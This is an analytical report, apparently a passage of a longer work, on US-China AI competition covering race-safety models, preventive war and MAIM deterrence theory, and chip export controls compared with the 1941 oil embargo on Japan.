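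The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an example of a false belief in a close race. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union was about to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs helped show that it had only a handful. This removed one reason for alarm, but the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so a government that knows it is ahead does not always slow down.

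A wide gap might not be safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study the same trade-off in a race between states and look at the leader and the follower separately. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a distant follower has no chance of winning, so it may as well be careful. But luck also matters in a real race, and a follower that expects to lose gives up little by gambling. If it hates losing enough, a wider gap could make it more reckless.

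The gaps measured in late 2026 make the race between the United States and China look close, and in these models close races are less safe. Evidence of a much larger lead in unreleased models could let American companies take more care, but it could also frighten China into taking less, or tempt it to attack before the lead grew. Learning that being first is not decisive would be more reliably calming. It would reduce e by making losing matter less. When e is 0.1, a gap of 0.1 is enough for the leader to choose full safety.

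### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the Perry World House collection about whether moving faster would make the contest safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when each government has to guess what the other can do and where its red lines are. She cites the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quicker transition would shorten that period of uncertainty. She also hopes that AGI would help by simulating crises, so that leaders could see how a blockade or sanctions might look to the other side.

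Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had written policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He accepts that better procedures might explain part of this change, but says companies would then also be fixing more of the known problems before release, and they were not. He expects several kinds of crisis, including a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene.

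Kreps worries mostly about wars that begin in misunderstanding, while Brundage gives more weight to accidents and misuse. Secrecy could make misunderstanding more likely but also reduce corner-cutting, which it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Kreps and Brundage also have different timetables. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, which would be a very long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI had not reached that point by October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models tried 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work and could "not yet" automate that work. But progress since 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's timetable than to Kreps's. If AGI is only a few years away anyway,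 speeding up would do less to shorten the period of ambiguity.

Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs. The editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely, and METR's assessment suggests that it does. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but removed most of the best evidence because it could help other developers go faster. Companies have more reason to hide their methods when those methods are more valuable in a race. The abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to test, according to a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

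The two papers are closer on monitoring than their titles suggest. Both recommend that governments track large concentrations of computing power and develop audits that reveal as few secrets as possible. Governments could do this without speeding up AI development. Speeding up would just shorten the wait for AGI, which helps only if AGI's arrival ends the uncertainty. If the contest has no clear finish line, as *The Myth of the AI Race* argues, governments could rush through one period of uncertainty and enter another, with more powerful systems on both sides.

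## Power shifts and the temptation to attack first

A government that expects its rival to gain a large advantage can race, settle for second place, or use force before that happens. Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Writers on AI often merge two modern theories that develop his idea, although the theories differ on which state is dangerous.

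### The challenger and the declining state

*The War Ledger* (1980), by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, set out power transition theory, which holds that war is least likely when one state is much stronger than the rest, and most likely when a challenger that dislikes the international order comes close to the leader's power. Organski and Kugler measured power by national income. Among the leading powers they studied, war broke out only when one was overtaking another, and then in about half of the cases. The sample is small, and the world wars dominate it. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) popularized a version of the theory and applied it to the United States and China. He counted 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war, though critics dispute his choice of cases.

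In preventive war theory, a state that is falling behind may attack now because it expects to be weaker later. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the typical aggressor is still militarily strong but expects a deep decline that it cannot reverse. One of his main examples is Germany in 1914, whose generals thought that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat.

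According to power transition theory, a rising state that is content with the international order is fairly harmless, as the United States was when it overtook Britain. Preventive war theory is less reassuring, because a state that is content today may want more once it is stronger. Even a wide gap in power can be dangerous if the leading state expects to lose its lead suddenly.

### Why promises of restraint fail

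War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is a commitment problem: a rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong.

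Suppose that two states divide something valuable in every period. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance from the next period onwards. Let δ be how much each period matters relative to the one before, and c the declining state's cost of war, in units of what the stake is worth in one period. The declining state attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

even if the rising state offers it the whole stake for the current period.

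For example, suppose the stake is worth 1 in each period, δ is 0.9, and c is 2, so the stake is worth 10 in total. The rising state's chance of winning is 50 percent now and will be 60 percent later. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of 10 minus 2, or 3. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in this period. After that, the rising state only has to offer enough to prevent a war, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, so the declining state attacks. If the rising state could bind itself to leave the declining state 40 percent of the stake forever, the declining state would get 4 and have no reason to fight. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to rise only to 55 percent, the declining state would not attack even without a binding promise.

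In this model, the cost of war has little effect on whether a declining state attacks first. If it waits, the rising state can later demand concessions worth as much as the war would have cost. The formula does not hold for very destructive wars, because the declining state cannot concede more than it has.

Fearon took the shift in power as given, but states often cause such shifts by investing in weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a rival who can see the investment should be able to deter it by threatening to attack. In their account, preventive wars happen mainly when the investment is hard to see. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Much of the AI work that could shift power is also hard to see, because it happens on companies' internal models.

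### Who is rising in AI

Whether the United States or China is the declining state depends on the measure. The table combines the last section's comparisons of models and chips with World Bank GDP figures and standard estimates of electricity generation.

| Measure | Who is ahead | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | United States | China fell from about three-quarters of the US level in 2021 to under two-thirds in 2024 |
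| GDP adjusted for prices | China | China gaining |
| Best public models | United States, by about three months | No clear trend overall; China gaining in cybersecurity |
| AI computing capacity | United States, with 72 percent to China's 10 | United States gaining |
| Electricity generation | China, with more than twice as much | China gaining |

Ferguson's working paper for the Hoover Institution (2026) lists other inputs too: advanced chip factories and their machines, elite engineers, the electricians who build data centres, and capital markets. The two countries' strengths differ enough that no single index would show which is ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* allows that AGI could reduce either country's power as well as increase it.

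In power transition theory, national income matters most. China's income has been falling further behind that of the United States at market exchange rates, which should make a war less likely, but it is already larger when adjusted for prices. In preventive war theory, each government's expectations about future power matter most. An American official who thinks that AI will soon depend mostly on electricity could see the United States as the declining power. A Chinese official who thinks that chips are decisive, and that AI is speeding up American research, could see China as the declining power, although most writers on the two countries describe it as the rising one. Both governments could therefore believe that they are in decline, which would give each a reason to act first.

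At present, neither the United States nor China seems to expect its position in AI to decline, and without that expectation neither has a motive for preventive war. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they don't see a profound disadvantage approaching, and that they expect a gradual contest in which adoption and open models matter as much as raw ability.

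### When an attack would seem worthwhile

A simple rule shows how much depends on these beliefs. Let q be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival's AI would be decisive, s the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss if the rival succeeded, and C the expected cost of attacking. The government attacks if

q × s × L > C.

Suppose that s is 0.3, L is 100 and C is 10. A government that puts q at 0.2 expects an attack to save it 6, which is less than C, so it does not attack. A government that puts q at 0.5 expects to save 15, which is more than C, so it attacks. The technology, targets and weapons are the same in both cases, and the governments differ only in their estimates of q.

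With these numbers, attacking makes sense only if q is more than a third. In the example of a bet on being first, a government raced if it put the chance that being first was decisive above 12.5 percent. A hawk who put that chance at 30 percent would race but not attack. The size of the gap depends on invented numbers, but attacking will generally require more confidence than racing, because it brings greater losses and may not work.

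Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a rival has a strong reason to stop the leader. In the rule above, if an American argument for racing convinced Beijing, it would raise China's q as well. A high q does not guarantee an attack, though, because C and s also matter.

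RAND's *Infinite Potential* provides some evidence that believing in a first-mover advantage affects what people recommend. RAND is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Participants in its exercise first received intelligence reports that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then asked for government support after passing a threshold it called AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Recommending something in an exercise is much easier than deciding to attack, so this is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

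The United States has considered a preventive attack on China before. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. Kennedy's envoy raised the possibility of joint action with the Soviet leader, who showed no interest. A State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that an attack would at best delay China's nuclear program. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. American officials intensely disliked the prospect of a Chinese bomb, but their estimates of q and s were too low for an attack to seem worthwhile.

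### RAND's four variables

Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed preventive attack more fully in a RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using four variables and three scenarios. Jack Clark (2025) quotes their list of variables in *Import AI 430*. He co-founded Anthropic, which may contribute to the danger he is discussing.

The expected shift in power is the variable most specific to AI. According to RAND, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring enormous economic growth and a decisive military edge, think the change will be fast, and think the first country to get there will keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state has time to catch up. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace suggests that change could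 be rapid, but open models catch up quickly, which suggests that a lead would not last.

The decision to attack also depends on how well the attack would work. A missile can destroy a data centre but not what researchers know or every copy of a trained model, so an attack is more likely to delay a programme than to end it. In the rule above, a short delay would count for much less than the full L, but a delay could still be very valuable to a state that used it to catch up.

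The consequences for the attacker range from very minor, for an undetected cyberattack, to nuclear retaliation. Less risky attacks are generally less effective, so a government cannot assume that destroying a programme would be as safe as disrupting one.

Finally, a government gains less from keeping the peace now if it expects to fight its rival later or be extorted by it. Suppose it expects to bear half the cost of a war eventually, even if it doesn't attack. The additional cost of attacking then falls from 10 to 5, and q only has to be more than one in six. The dispute over Taiwan could therefore make an attack on an AI programme more likely, even if AI had nothing to do with the dispute.

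Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The usual worry is the reverse, that China might attack to stop an American breakthrough.

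The decision rule suggests why they could be right. Before anyone has AGI, states can only guess its value. A state that has it knows much better what it can do, and may be able to use it to sabotage a rival with little effort. On the other hand, a state has less to fear from losing its own monopoly than from facing someone else's. If q rises to 0.8 and s to 0.5 while L falls to 40, an attack saves 16 and is still worthwhile at a cost of 10. The main historical precedent points the other way, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its own atomic monopoly.

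Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become would help leaders prepare, but could also persuade them that an attack was worthwhile. Keeping quiet would probably not work for long, because companies advertise their progress. A government that learned of a breakthrough suddenly, with no time to find out how quickly others could copy it, might also be more likely to panic.

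### Rendall and colleagues on preventive war

Rendall and colleagues consider war one of three dangers of a race to superintelligence, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. They doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect leaders who have never dealt with anything like it to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine either country doing that to prevent something that looked harmless.

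But they do not rule it out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take a similar risk to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's best AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They also warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to lead to war.

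Kennedy blockaded Cuba even though Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, thought the Soviet missiles there barely changed the military balance. This supports the idea that a state will run great risks over a shift in power that may be more apparent than real. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Americans had photographs of the missiles, could demand their removal, and could check that the Soviets had complied. A government that suspected an intelligence explosion would have much less to photograph, and it is not clear what it could demand. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a rough estimate of how much the company had sped up.

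Leaders may also be taking rapid AI progress more seriously than Rendall and colleagues expect. Some of President Biden's advisers did, but they responded with export controls and support for American companies. Believing that AI will be decisive therefore does not lead directly to violence when a government has peaceful ways to keep its lead. The belief would be more dangerous in a government that thought it had run out of them.

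### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in his chapter for Perry World House that a race for AI can frighten leaders or make them overconfident, but that to attack, they would also have to conclude that force would help. He thinks this decision depends more on how close leaders believe AGI is than on how close it really is. China's leaders might not want to attack even if they expected the United States to build AGI first. They could be content to follow quickly, steal what they could, and put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

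An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. The methods could range from missiles and assassination to sabotage that the victim mistakes for an accident. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear programmes.

Mueller describes three ways to avert such attacks. Denial means making an attack less likely to work, for example by hardening or hiding facilities and keeping spares, which lowers s. Punishment means threatening to retaliate, which raises C, but only if the victim can tell who attacked and the attacker believes the threat. This makes punishment a weak deterrent against cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for example by being open or sharing technology. It lowers q if the rival stops expecting domination, and L if the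 rival expects to share the benefits.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies mostly on denial. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive the arrival of AGI whoever developed it first. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to attack, so the strategy would reduce America's temptation to attack first as well as China's. The RAND work that Clark quotes similarly recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers".

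But resilience takes years to build, and those years could be dangerous. Suppose that China put q at 0.3, and thought an attack on American data centres had a 40 percent chance of success now but only 10 percent once they were dispersed. With the same L and C as before, an attack would save 12 now and 3 later, so China would have a reason to attack before the work was finished. Quieter measures, such as better cybersecurity, would be less likely to give China a reason to attack early.

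### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. He wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who have both called for the United States to compete harder with China. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

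Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it. A superpower would therefore disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance, by covertly spoiling training runs or, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Since AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, no state could expect its bid to succeed, and none would try. They think this already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their strategy combines this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen each country's economy and armed forces.

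Debs and Monteiro's argument supports part of this, because a threat to attack can deter an investment that the threatening state can see. Sabotage also does not have to be certain to succeed in order to deter. Suppose a government is considering racing for a prize of 100, with a 50 percent chance that being first is decisive. Racing raises its chance of being first by 0.4 and costs 5, so it expects to gain 15. If its rival could stop some attempts and do damage worth 20 each time, racing would no longer be worthwhile once the rival could stop more than 37.5 percent of them. If the government were sure that being first was decisive, that threshold would rise to about 58 percent. Deterrence matters more when the prize looks larger, but it also has to be more reliable.

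Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM can reply that an attacker would not need to hit them all. Training a frontier model takes many chips working together, and a cyberattack or a power cut could interrupt it. This reply is reasonable if a project depends on one enormous training run, but weaker if progress comes from many smaller experiments or if the important model has already been trained and copied.

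He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that offers absolute dominance. Defenders can reply that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. A state that does not know where the threshold is may stay well below it, and its rival can start with mild sabotage and escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance. But a vague threshold also makes it harder for a cautious state to be sure it is safe, and if the steps toward superintelligence really are small, each one is a poor reason to start a war.

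How well China can track American AI is the hardest question to answer with confidence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS expects China to follow it closely, because China has capable spies and American security is probably not good enough to keep them out. China should then have fairly accurate beliefs about whether American superintelligence would disempower it. But IAPS also points out that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, Chinese intelligence could know exactly what American companies were doing and still not see the danger in time.

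Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms. Suppose that a rival makes a real bid for dominance in one year out of 20, and that the service detects 80 percent of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of other years. Only about 30 percent of its alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be responding to a false one. In the earlier example, attacking made sense only if q was more than a third. A government that allowed for these errors would therefore not attack, and its threat to do so would deter less. If both countries had such services, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be 86 percent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

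Mazarr also argues that MAIM's nuclear comparison is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. MAIM also uses the threat of attack to deter research rather than another attack, and research goes on every day and is much harder to define than an attack.

Sabotage could also become routine. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between the United States and China, and finds that both sabotage each other if they play only once. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes the race even less stable. Repeated play can help. Suppose each country gains 3 points by sabotaging the other and loses 5 when the other sabotages it. In a single round, each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does,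 and both end up losing 2. Over many rounds, fear of endless retaliation can hold both back, but only if there is more than a 60 percent chance that each round leads to another. Mutual restraint would therefore be weakest when both sides believed AGI would soon end the contest, because they would think another round less likely.

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium instead. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and above all make their AI industries and societies harder to damage. This conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Hardening data centres makes attacks less tempting but bids for dominance more tempting. MAIM is therefore the better choice if a sudden monopoly is the greater danger, and resilience is better if progress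 will be slow and uneven. Hiding data centres would also make the investment harder to see, which is when Debs and Monteiro expect preventive wars.

The promise not to attack has the weakness Fearon identified, since a government could break it once it became frightened enough. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Resilience is more dependable because it does not require trust. A Chinese official who does not believe American promises can still see that an attack on American data centres would fail.

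## Chip export controls and the comparison with embargo crises

A state that fears a rival's AI can also try to deny the rival the inputs needed to build it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Critics often compare this policy with the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months after the embargo began.

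### Japan and American oil

Japan produced only about 7 percent of the oil it used in the late 1930s, according to the historian Daniel Yergin in *The Prize* (1991). About 80 percent came from the United States and another 10 percent from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its ships, trucks and aircraft ran mostly on fuel from a country that opposed the war.

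The United States cut back trade with Japan in stages. In July 1940 it began to require licences for exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron. That September, as Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina, it stopped selling Japan scrap iron altogether. President Franklin Roosevelt let most oil exports continue. On 24 July 1941 he said publicly that if the United States had cut off the oil, Japan would probably have tried to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies a year earlier.

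By then Japanese troops were moving into southern Indochina, much closer to those oilfields. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed a government licence to pay for anything. He did not announce an oil embargo, but the officials who ran the freeze, among them Dean Acheson of the State Department, never released any money for oil. The British and Dutch imposed freezes of their own. Jonathan Utley argues in *Going to War with Japan* (1985) that Roosevelt had meant to let some oil through and discovered only in September that none was moving. By then, resuming sales would have looked like a retreat. Other historians, including Waldo Heinrichs, think that Roosevelt wanted the tougher policy, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

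On 31 July 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil would last two years, or 18 months in a war. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour, or about 24 million barrels a year. The post-war United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Japan had about 43 million barrels for all purposes when it attacked Pearl Harbor.

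The obvious replacement was the Dutch East Indies, whose oilfields had produced about 65 million barrels in 1940, more than Japan consumed. In November 1941, planners told the emperor that captured fields would supply only about 2 million barrels in the first year but 28 million in the third. The navy assumed the United States would fight if Japan attacked the Dutch and British colonies. The Philippines, then an American possession, also lay beside the tanker route home. Japan therefore planned to attack American forces at the same time.

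On 6 September 1941, Japan's government decided to prepare for war by late October unless diplomacy succeeded, and it later extended the deadline. In November it offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. American officials drafted a three-month truce with limited oil sales but never offered it. Instead, Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China. Japan's leaders made the final decision for war on 1 December.

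Historians disagree about whether the embargo caused the war or hastened one that Japan had already chosen. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders had resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the path to war back to army officers who concluded from the First World War that Japan needed an empire that could supply its own wars. But the July resolution set no date, and many naval officers still hoped to avoid fighting the United States. After the freeze, every month of delay left the navy with less fuel, and Nagano pressed for an early decision.

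The embargo most likely gave a deadline to Japanese leaders who were already willing to risk war. It could do this because they would not give up their war in China, which was the condition for getting the oil back.

### Trade expectations theory

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) extends his work on declining powers to include trade. Liberals generally expect trade to prevent war, since states do not want to lose the benefits. Realists expect dependence to make war more likely, since a dependent state is vulnerable and may want to seize control of its supplies. Copeland argues that both can be right, because dependence keeps a state peaceful while it expects trade to continue but makes it more likely to fight when it expects to be cut off.

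A simple version of the theory gives peace the value

pb − (1 − p)c,

where p is the chance that trade continues, b is the benefit of trade, and c is the cost of losing it. Suppose that b is 10 and c is 20 for a dependent state, and that it values going to war at −5. It prefers peace as long as p is more than 50 percent. If another state depends on trade a fifth as much, with b at 2 and c at 4, it has no economic reason to fight even if it is certain to be cut off. But when both are confident that trade will continue, war would cost the dependent state 15 and the other only 7, so dependence is also the stronger restraint.

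Copeland, who treats Japan as one of his main cases, traces its pessimism about trade to the 1930s, when the United States raised tariffs and the European empires favoured their own colonies. But a state can cause its own pessimism, which is one problem with his theory. Japan expected to lose American oil largely because of what it was doing in China and Indochina, so its expectations cannot fully explain its aggression.

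Five conditions seem to have made the 1941 oil embargo so dangerous. Japan vitally needed oil, had no substitute for it, and had limited time before its reserves ran out. It also had a target worth seizing, and there was no deal that both governments would accept. We can't tell from one war whether all five conditions are necessary, but they are a better basis for judging the chip controls than the word "embargo".

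### Controls on chips since 2022

US rules issued on 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls within the Commerce Department, tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on more chipmaking equipment.

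In January 2025, just before Joe Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. By then it had also blocked sales of the H20, but reversed that decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips. The remark recalled the nineteenth century, when Britain used force to keep China's market open to opium.

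In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which *The Myth of the AI Race* calls Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The number sold to China cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

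The United States tightened its controls again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that companies now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and it formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

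As in 1941, outsiders may find it hard to tell who is making the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes tension between the Treasury and Commerce Departments over how quickly to act. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the next rule would reflect the president's intentions or those of the department that wrote it.

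### Smuggling

Some chips reach China despite the export controls. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them.

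Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, though it reportedly kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire thinks the most important question is how many chips reached China, and Huang did not answer it.

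Japan had no similar way around the oil embargo, because nobody could have smuggled it tens of millions of barrels a year. Smuggled chips make China less desperate, but they also make its computing power harder to estimate. If the number of smuggled chips is large, the usual estimate that China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is too low, and American officials could be overestimating their lead.

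### How much China needs the chips

Beijing's refusal of H20 chips is the best evidence that American chips are not a vital need for China. Japan in 1941 would hardly have refused American oil. The refusal could still be consistent with planning for a conflict, since a government that expected to lose its supplies later might accept a shortage now to build up its own industry. But it shows that Chinese officials thought their country could manage without H20s for a while.

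China also has a partial substitute in its own chips. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC of the two companies' shares of the Chinese market for data centre AI chips in the first half of the year. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese suppliers together hold more than half the market. These shares overstate China's progress, because Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia if both governments let them.

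Total computing power is a better measure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, and Nvidia roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, mainly because China cannot buy the machines that make the densest chips and is unlikely to build its own before then.

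Embargoes often encourage the target to make the restricted goods itself. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of South Korea, which developed domestic suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals in 2019. Zhang (2026), who studies China's technology industry at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks that American controls have similarly sped up Chinese companies' search for alternatives, while also raising their costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reportedly designed its V4 model to work closely with chips from Huawei and Cambricon. But the most advanced chipmaking machines are much harder to replace than chemicals, so the South Korean case is a poor guide to how long China will need to replace them.

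Späth points out that depending on others for chips is in one way worse than depending on them for oil, because oil usually has many sellers, while one or two companies control each of several steps in making AI chips. But having several sellers did not help Japan, because the Americans, British and Dutch all stopped selling it oil at about the same time.

By Copeland's reasoning, Chinese substitutes for foreign chips have two opposite effects on the risk of war. They lower it by making a cut-off less harmful to China, but they also raise it by reducing what China would lose by breaking off trade. The first effect matters more while China expects tighter controls, and the second matters more while it expects the chip trade to recover.

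### A slower clock

An army burns oil once, but a data centre can use the same chip for years. Suppose a country has two years' supply of oil and 100 units of computing power, and loses 15 percent of its remaining chips each year to breakdowns and ageing. If it can get no more of either, after two years it will have no oil but about 72 units of computing power.

A partial cut-off is even less like Japan's situation in 1941. If the same country had been adding 40 units of computing power a year and the controls reduce that to 20, its stock still grows, but eventually levels off at 133 units instead of 267. Its AI progress slows, but it does not reach a date after which its forces cannot fight. Most of China's ships, missiles and aircraft don't need the most advanced chips, so a shortage would not stop them from operating, as a lack of fuel would have stopped Japan's.

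The controls could still create a different kind of time pressure if China falls further behind each year. If both countries' computing power doubles annually, a constant four-year lag means China always has a sixteenth as much as the United States, and the absolute gap doubles every year. That could create a motive for preventive war, but only in a government that expected AI to be decisive. In 1941, by contrast, Admiral Nagano could calculate from the Japanese navy's fuel consumption how long its oil would last.

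### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is the nearest equivalent to the Dutch oilfields, since the company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips there. China claims the island for reasons unrelated to chips, so the question is whether the plants make China more tempted to invade.

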